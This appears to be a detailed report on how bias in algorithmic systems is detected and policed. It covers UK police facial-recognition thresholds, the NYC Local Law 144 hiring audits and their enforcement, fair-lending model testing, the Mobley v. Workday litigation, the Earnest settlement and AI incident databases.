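The rate of false matches for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the combined rate for Black people understates the risk to Black women. A false match makes a person a possible suspect for no reason. An officer is supposed to compare the pictures before any arrest, and that check is the only protection left.

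NPL's earlier test of live systems, published in 2023, found that bias depended on the threshold. At the setting NPL recommended, differences between racial groups were not statistically significant, but at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. A police force that lowers the threshold can therefore introduce bias even if the software passed a test.

Something similar happened with the retrospective system. According to documents obtained by the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police restored the lower threshold the following month. Both percentages include false matches, so the police could not tell from them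 how many useful leads they had lost in exchange for less bias.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, said in December 2025 that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then police leaders had known for more than a year. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, in which independent tests had found no significant bias, and would try it out in 2026.

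The Joint Committee on Human Rights observed in September 2026 that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the UK, and it called for a new regulator and a dedicated AI law. That regulator would help in a case like this only if someone had a duty to send it the test results.

### Outside tests and inside access

Global Witness did not need permission for its tests, and Meta could not choose the adverts or delay the report. But Global Witness had only the information Facebook gives advertisers. This was enough to show that men and women saw different adverts, but not to identify which data caused the difference. Imana and colleagues went further by switching one component on and off, but they still had to infer race from location and guess at Meta's baseline.

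The researchers who studied the health-care algorithm could identify the cause of the bias and test a remedy because they had the algorithm's scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and data on the patients' health. NPL could measure exact error rates because it knew who was in each photograph. No outsider could have obtained those rates by observing arrests, because the police do not publish the searches that did not lead to one.

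Investigators with inside access depend on the organisation they are investigating, and who controls publication matters about as much as who can see the data. Guidehouse worked from numbers that Meta supplied. The public learned of NPL's findings on the retrospective system more than a year after police leaders did. Amsterdam's journalists could publish freely, but only because the city chose to open its files.

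Imana and colleagues suggest that test adverts like theirs could strengthen an official review. The reviewer would compare the figures a company reports with results the company did not supply, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance.

### Why these cases cannot show how common bias is

Investigators choose systems and tests that they expect to reveal bias. Global Witness advertised jobs traditionally associated with one sex, and the health-care researchers picked a widely used algorithm whose prediction target looked questionable. Editors and journals are also more likely to publish a finding of bias than a finding that a system treated everyone alike.

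Published investigations can overstate how common bias is when journalists choose systems based on complaints and tips. Suppose a country has 1,000 hiring tools, of which 100 are seriously biased. If journalists investigate 20 tools after complaints and tips, and 15 turn out to be seriously biased, three-quarters of the published investigations will find serious bias, although only a tenth of all the tools have it. Investigations can also understate the problem. Organisations that open their files, as Amsterdam did, may be more careful than those that refuse, so the worst systems may be ones that no outsider has examined.

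Estimating how common bias is would require testing every tool in a random sample, whether or not the owners agreed. In the invented country, an estimate based on a random sample of 100 tools would usually be within about six percentage points of the true share of biased tools. Journalists and researchers cannot compel firms to take part, but a regulator with the power to inspect could.

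## Studies of whether firms and regulators follow the rules

Researchers have studied compliance most closely under New York City's hiring law and in US lending. In New York, few employers published a bias audit, and the city rarely looked for those that had not. In lending, where regulators have inspected banks routinely for decades, every regulated lender in the main study had a team responsible for preventing discrimination. None of these studies measured whether the rules made decisions fairer to applicants.

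### A search of 391 employers' websites

Local Law 144 requires employers to post a yearly bias audit and to notify candidates that they use an automated tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audit or the notice. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

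The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed the false positives.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

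Only 11 employers posted both documents, but the others did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or it might send its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. An employer would be in breach, however, if it had not posted the documents because it had never heard of the law or had decided not to publish a bad audit.

An employer might also have concluded that the law does not cover its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A tool seems to fall outside the rules if, for example, its score and an interview each count for half of the decision. Two employers with identical software can have different duties depending on how their managers use it, and an outsider cannot tell which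 employer the rules cover. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor breach.

It also makes the compliance rate impossible to calculate. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean 90% complied. If 200 did, the rate would be 9%.

The magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote to the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed, so the search had undercounted audits. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply. The law changed that employer's practice, but nobody knows whether its recruiters treat applicants more fairly than the software would have.

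### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

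In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. This result is closer than it looks to that of Wright and colleagues, who found only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If the 9 low ones were scattered at random, about half the reports would contain at least one.

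Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

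s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If 45 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected, and another 100 applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 72.5%. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

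Some audits contained no real evidence about the tool. About one report in six used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random-number generator. Other audits didn't show how the employer's own applicants fared. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share the same underlying results. This may be lawful, because the city allows employers to pool their records.

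An official could have found many of the faults by reading the audits. The law requires the date on which the employer began using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the most-selected group, as the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

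### What auditors see before publication

The audits that employers publish may also be the favourable ones. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Wright and colleagues report from these interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Some auditors also believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

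Employers have a motive to withhold a bad audit result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. At $1,500 a day, a year without a published audit could cost up to about $547,500 for a single continuing violation, but a large lawsuit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool.

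The interviews also help explain why some audits were poor. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records, and several auditors had to fight vendors for access. One said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Auditors also said people still inferred race and sex from names, although the city forbids this. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is female.

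Auditors disagreed about what independence requires. Many had worked for their clients before, and some sold them advice as well as audits. A few early audits came from another department of the employer being audited. Cen and Alur distinguish "external" auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from "third-party" auditors, whom it does not. By that definition, even a properly independent auditor in New York is only external. US companies also hire their own financial auditors, but a public board oversees those auditors' work, and New York has no such body for bias audits.

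Only 17 of the 42 people the researchers invited took part, so the study cannot show how common any of these practices is. Auditors also stand to gain from a stricter law, which would bring them more work. But the study did reveal audits that clients paid for and did not post, which a search of websites could not have found.

### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received two complaints in that period.

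There could have been so few complaints because employers were obeying the law or because complaints weren't reaching the department. To test the second explanation, the Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's line for questions and complaints, as if they wanted to report an employer. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law.

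Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices, but a candidate who never received a notice will seldom know that the employer used one.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

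The 32 companies in the review came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had complied at least in part, and it could not have found one that had published nothing.

The department argued that it lacked the means to do more. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, given in June 2025, the then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025). She described an "education-first approach". The department also told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because the department relied mainly on complaints and a review of firms that had published audits.

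The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find breaches that no one has reported. It also declined to investigate every potential violation that the Comptroller's staff had found, but said it might look at some.

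The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its recent work has focused on prices, subscriptions and customer service as well as algorithmic decisions. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research on how these tools affect employees.

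The department has changed its strategy and is now better able to enforce Local Law 144, but this does not show that it is enforcing the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. The clearest sign of change would be if the department asked employers that have published nothing whether they use a tool.

### How lenders test their models

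US law has banned discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and lenders have used statistical scores for most of that time. Regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can supervise lenders, which means sending examiners to inspect a lender's records and methods even if nobody has complained about it or suspects it of anything.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. The details vary from firm to firm, but the usual routine is as follows:

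1. Staff rate each model by how directly it affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the fullest tests.
2. They review the model's inputs. Some firms sort these into green for inputs with a clear link to credit, yellow for those that need study, and red for those that nobody may use, such as race or a close proxy for it.
3. For the riskiest models, they compare results between groups, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio. They usually have to estimate race from names and addresses.
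4. If the gap exceeds the firm's own limit, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.
5. Managers decide whether to adopt the alternative. If the firm wants to launch a model with a remaining gap, staff often write a memo for the regulator that justifies it.

At the third step, one lender compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates. It considers the model low-risk if the predicted differences between groups are no larger than the past ones, so a model that reproduces the past differences exactly would pass.

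The search for alternatives varies even more. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several said this no longer works for complex models. A model with hundreds of inputs can usually recover the lost information from the others. A few firms build thousands of versions and choose the fairest among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. At the other extreme, one lawyer's firm often runs no statistical test on a model that uses ordinary credit data, partly because it is not sure what it would change.

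Participants said inspections drive this work more than lawsuits do. One lawyer said the firm searched for alternatives mostly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Staff also cite other lenders' settlements with regulators when they want their own firm to do more. Firms seem to do little testing beyond what inspectors look for. Lenders mostly test for gaps by race and sex, although the law also protects other traits, such as age. An engineer explained that firms saw no need to go further while regulators were satisfied. A vendor who had seen no regular testing in insurance thought insurers would not start unless forced to.

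The researchers found their interviewees largely through their own contacts and spoke to nobody from small lenders or state regulators. The interviewees were describing motives and may have wanted their firms to look good, but much of what they said was unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. Supervision may not explain the whole difference between lenders and employers, because banks also have long experience of checking their models for financial risk and good records of who repaid.

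### Who decides, and who may see the data

A lender's fair-lending team can only advise. Several participants said it was normal for an executive to decide that a fairer model costs too much, keep the original and accept the legal risk.

Most of the arguments concern how much accuracy the firm should give up. Some lenders score a model from 0 to 1 by how well it separates people who repay from people who default. A vendor described modellers who rejected a fairer model because it scored 0.49 and their existing one scored 0.50, a loss of 2%. Yet firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. The vendor asked why a loss that is acceptable for convenience is unacceptable for reducing discrimination. The comparison is not exact, since the fairer model would also decline with age and end up lower still, but it makes refusing to give up any accuracy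 hard to defend.

Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. They fear that modellers who could see applicants' race might use it, which would be disparate treatment. A second team therefore tests the finished model, and at some firms that team is not allowed to show the modellers the results. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because of this separation.

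Some firms have begun to relax it. One gives its modellers a program that estimates the gap between groups without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could gradually work out people's race from the changes in the result. Lenders also tend to avoid methods that use race during training to reduce the gap between groups. Black and colleagues think the legal danger is smaller than lenders believe, but by avoiding these methods lenders are left with weaker ones.

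An institution can end up with a file that satisfies an inspector without having improved the model much. An engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of the search for alternatives, and that this is very different from trying to find one.

### Publication, complaints and supervision

| | Publication | Complaints | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The employer, then a reader | A person who suspects a breach | An inspector |
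| Can it expose a firm that does nothing? | Not if outsiders cannot tell whether the duty applies | Only if someone knows about the tool | Yes, at the next inspection |
| Who sees the results | Anyone | The authority | The firm and the regulator |
| Evidence so far | 18 audits among 391 employers | Two complaints in two years | Routine testing at large lenders |
| Main weakness | Firms can withhold bad results | Few people know enough to complain | Secrecy, and dependence on the regulator's will |

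Supervision has the best record of getting firms to test, because an inspector can question a firm that has published nothing. But it is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests led to fairer loans. It can also end quickly. Under the second Trump administration, the CFPB said in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. According to Black and colleagues, this essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact, even before the agency changed the credit rules.

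Published audits are harder to withdraw once someone else has a copy. Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them all on a public website.

That would make audits easier to find but would not show which employers should have filed one. To find out, the regulator would have to ask a random sample of employers, including those with no audit, which tools they use and how much weight they give them. It could also use the answers to calculate the compliance rate, which Wright and colleagues could not do. It is doubtful that New York's agency can require employers to answer. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows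 proactive enforcement but the agency rarely attempts it. The city similarly relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Whether weak audits do more harm than good

Some critics think a weak audit can be worse than none because it makes a poor tool look respectable, a problem they call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One audit that relied entirely on test data marked every result green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and none of its published audits recorded a failure.

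Press coverage can add to the false assurance. Some reports have said that the New York law makes employers prove their software is not sexist or racist. The ACLU of Florida objects to this description because the audits cover only some kinds of tool and are incomplete even for those.

Defenders of the law reply that a flawed start is better than none. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly. A published ratio can also support a lawsuit. Critics rely on the published audits too, because without them Gerchick and colleagues could not have found that half contained a ratio below 0.8.

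The reply is convincing for an audit that uses real applicants and states how many are missing, because a careful reader can find the problem whatever the employer claims. It is not convincing for an audit based on random scores, which contains no information about the tool but still gives the employer a certificate to show. A city could keep most of the benefit by rejecting test data that did not come from the tool and by barring auditors from saying a tool has passed when the law sets no pass mark.

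None of these studies tested whether an audit makes people trust a tool more. Employers choosing software are probably at greater risk of being misled than job seekers, because they are more likely to see the vendor's claim and have less reason to doubt it. The students in New York could seldom find an audit, and the audits they did find contained too little explanation to guide a decision.

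## Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports

Evidence of bias can also begin with someone who suspects that a system rejected them unfairly. The most closely watched US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, started in February 2023 and has not reached trial. The rulings so far deal with who can be sued and who can join the suit, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### One man's hundred rejections

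Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and that all of them rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection 55 minutes later. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that closely matched his existing contract work there. His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred both his race and his approximate age.

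A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but it could also come from an employer's own simple rule, such as a required licence. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers. For jobs where only 2% of applicants get an offer, about one in eight would get none. Even a very unlikely run of rejections would not show whether the cause was Mobley's race, age or disability, or something else on his CV.

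At this early stage, however, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make discrimination plausible. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that they did, although Mobley could not say who had been hired for any of the jobs.

### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Workday argued that US employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only sells software. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates.

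The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the software is not liable, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The judge also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

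Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged no facts to support it. This left the disparate impact claim, for which Mobley must show that the software causes a gap between groups.

### Who can join the age claim

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. In a collective action of this kind, people take part only if they sign up. The invitation covers anyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if:

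- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

At this point, Mobley needed only substantial allegations that one common practice had affected everyone in the group, not proof of bias. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that if discrimination had been that widespread, this was no reason to leave people uninformed.

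Applicants can't tell whether they meet the first condition, because only Workday and its customers know who switched on the AI features. The plaintiffs proposed letting people pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers, but Workday said this would harm its business. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that the judge would instead let Workday give an outside administrator a list of employers that had used the features, and the administrator would check each person's eligibility.

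### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court could still overturn the ruling. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner.

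The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then argued that it could do so through proxies such as career breaks and medical leave, and the judge allowed the revised claim on 22 June, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. That reasoning could extend California law to applicants in other states. A new claim about Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so its dismissal is not evidence of how the software treats them.

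More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says these people report the same results, rejection or silence, whether the employer was one of the 112 that had switched on a disputed feature or one of nearly 500 that had not.

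The comparison between employers is weak evidence because people join a lawsuit like this after repeated rejections. They would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the AI made rejection more likely. A proper comparison needs the results of all applicants, including younger ones and those who were hired.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as the employers' agent? | Yes, if it really performs the role that the plaintiffs allege |
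| Can job applicants claim disparate impact by age? | Yes in this court, but two appeals courts disagree |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed, though the plaintiffs may ask to revive it if they find evidence |
| Can older applicants sue together? | Provisionally, with a hearing on 9 March 2027 |
| Can the wider class action go ahead? | Undecided, with a hearing on the same day |
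| Does the software put any group at a disadvantage? | Undecided |

### What the court could learn that no audit contains

In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, the plaintiffs could obtain much better data than New York's law requires audits to contain. Those audits need not cover age or disability, and they do not follow one person's applications from employer to employer. The records of Workday and its customers should show which features each employer used and when, what score each applicant received, and what the employer then decided. These records often include graduation years, which an analyst can use to estimate age.

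With these records, an analyst could compare results before and after an employer switched on a feature. Suppose the interview rate stayed at 10% for applicants under 40 but fell from 9% to 6% for older applicants, which lowered the impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.60. If the rates stayed at 10% and 9% over the same period at similar employers that never used the feature, the software would be the most likely cause of the drop.

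The plaintiffs have had trouble getting applicant data. In May 2026 a second judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. She found that Workday did not control the records because its contracts gave it no right to take them on demand. In July the court added that Workday did not possess them either, although they sit on its servers, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. The plaintiffs can demand the records from each employer separately, but some employers had already told them to ask Workday. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they did obtain contain no ages.

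Judge Beeler also let Workday keep its own bias tests secret. Its lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential communications between lawyer and client. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not end the protection. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results. Maatman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias testing for this reason. If many companies do this, the people suing will seldom see the most direct evidence about a tool. California's employment rules allow a firm to get credit for its tests in court, but the firm would presumably have to disclose them to do so.

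Workday had to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports may show what Workday knew about gaps between groups, but they cover only one employer. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the court said even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence.

A lawsuit can also fail for reasons unrelated to the software. In January 2026, Judge Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* could handle a class action and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

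### The Earnest settlement

Unlike a rejected applicant, a state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing it. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applications.

The attorney general traced the alleged racial disparity largely to one input, the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, so the input made them less likely to get a loan and more likely to get worse terms. In a hypothetical example, two nurses have the same income, debts and payment history, but one attended a college with a default rate of 4% and the other attended a college with a rate of 14%. If the lender deducts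 two points for each percentage point, their scores differ by 20 points because other former students of the two colleges defaulted at different rates.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that one of its rules automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The case ended in a settlement, so no court examined these claims or decided whether the default rate was a justified measure of risk.

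The settlement required Earnest to set up a written system for governing its models, test them for disparate impact, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and keep records of both the models and the tests. Earnest must also report regularly to the attorney general on its compliance. These duties resemble the routine of a large supervised lender, but they bind only one company, and the public does not automatically see the reports. Other lenders may still respond to the settlement, since Black and colleagues found that staff use such settlements to argue for more testing.

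### Public collections of incidents

Few cases of bias lead to a lawsuit or settlement, and two public collections try to record AI failures more broadly. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit links to published reports. Its editors decide whether a report describes harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan news articles worldwide, pick out those that seem to describe an incident or hazard, and group articles about the same event.

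Bias has been a common subject in the AI Incident Database since its early days. Mengyi Wei and Zhixuan Zhou analysed its entries in 2022 and sorted the ethical problems they found into eight types, including racial discrimination and unfair algorithms. But the share of entries that concern bias depends on how they are classified. A classification from researchers at MIT, for instance, puts discrimination in the same broad category as toxic content, so that category's total includes both chatbot insults and racial gaps in lending.

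The share of incidents that involve bias also depends on what else is in the news. Suppose a database adds 200 incidents in one year, 40 of them about bias. The next year it again adds 40 about bias, but reports of fake videos bring the total to 800. The share drops from 20% to 5%, although the number of bias incidents is the same. That number can also be misleading, because a famous lawsuit may prompt reporters to look into other hiring tools, which raises the count even if the tools have not changed.

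Some kinds of bias are also much easier to report than others. Anyone can photograph an offensive image caption and post it online, but when a hiring tool recommends one group slightly less often, no single applicant has anything comparable to show. The collections also count each event once, whatever its size, so a dispute over a billion job applications and one rude chatbot reply can each be a single entry. They help developers learn how similar systems have failed, but they cannot show how common bias is. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may eventually reveal cases that no newspaper covered, though those reports will go to the authorities.

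### What a rejected person does not know

Complaints, lawsuits and press reports all depend on someone noticing a problem. A rejected applicant usually knows only that they were rejected. To suspect that an AI system was biased, they would have to know that the employer used one. To have good grounds for the suspicion, they would also have to know how other applicants fared. Mobley is an exception because he applied so often, and through web addresses that named the vendor. Someone who applied for three jobs would not have seen a pattern. The difficulty of noticing bias may be one reason New York's agency received only two complaints in two years.

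The simplest proposed remedy is to notify applicants that a system will assess them. In the Workday case, a notice naming the tool would have given applicants the information they now need an administrator to check. One objection is that applicants who need the job can't realistically refuse the assessment. Another is that people will stop reading the notice if it appears on every careers page. A notice sent with the rejection would probably be more useful, because that is when people decide whether to complain.

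An explanation tells the person why the system reached its result. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score from the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that people in her position can ask how the system used their data to reach the result. Firms object that explanations expose trade secrets and teach applicants to game the system. On trade secrets, the court said that a firm can show the disputed information to a judge or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

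In the US, a lawsuit against another hiring vendor, Eightfold AI, may test a different way for applicants to get the same information. The applicants allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked their "likelihood of success". They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. If the courts agree that the Act applies, applicants could correct mistakes in their files. But even an accurate explanation covers only one person, so an applicant who learns that a long commute lowered their score still cannot tell whether the commuting rule excludes more Black applicants than white ones.

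For that, they would need group statistics, such as the selection rate for each group that applied for the job. EU law already gives employees something similar for pay, because they can ask for the average pay of men and women who do the same work. A right of this kind for job applicants would face several objections:

- in a small group, the figures could reveal an individual's result;
- many applicants do not state their race, so the rates may be wrong;
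- a gap might reflect real differences in qualifications, yet still lead to a lawsuit;
- employers might stop asking about race so that they had nothing to disclose.

A minimum group size would deal with the first objection and would still leave most groups at large employers in the data. If 2,000 people apply for a job, a group that makes up 5% of them has 100 members. The second and third objections are reasons to publish the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and to treat a gap as grounds for further questions rather than as proof. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a right to see the data is of little use if the employer can choose not to collect them.

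European law offers a compromise that doesn't require general disclosure. A German company twice refused to interview Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or why, but that a national court could treat its refusal to give any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. If courts applied this to screening software, an employer could keep its selection rates private, but refusing to disclose them might help the applicant's case.

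## How the meaning of bias differs between laws and settings

Even if rejected applicants could see every figure an employer holds, people would still disagree about whether the figures showed bias. In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it well. The employer has trained a screening tool on the past decisions of managers who distrusted the colleges that most of group B attended. The tool is not given anyone's race, but it has learned to give applicants from those colleges lower scores.

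The developer later removes the college from the inputs and retrains the tool on how well past employees did the job. Both versions recommend only people who could do the job.

| | Original tool | Corrected tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (A, B) | 40, 25 | 40, 40 |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Agrees with the managers' judgement | 100% of cases | 92.5% of cases |
| Right about who could do the job | 82.5% of cases | 90% of cases |

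The US Justice Department now holds a view of the law under which correcting the tool could itself be discrimination, depending on why the developer did it, even though most people would prefer the corrected tool.

### Unequal effects

Civil-rights groups and many US states judge a tool by its results, because rejected applicants lose the interview whether or not anyone meant to exclude them. By this standard the original tool is biased. It turns away half of the able people in group B and a fifth of those in group A, and the employer has no good reason for the difference.

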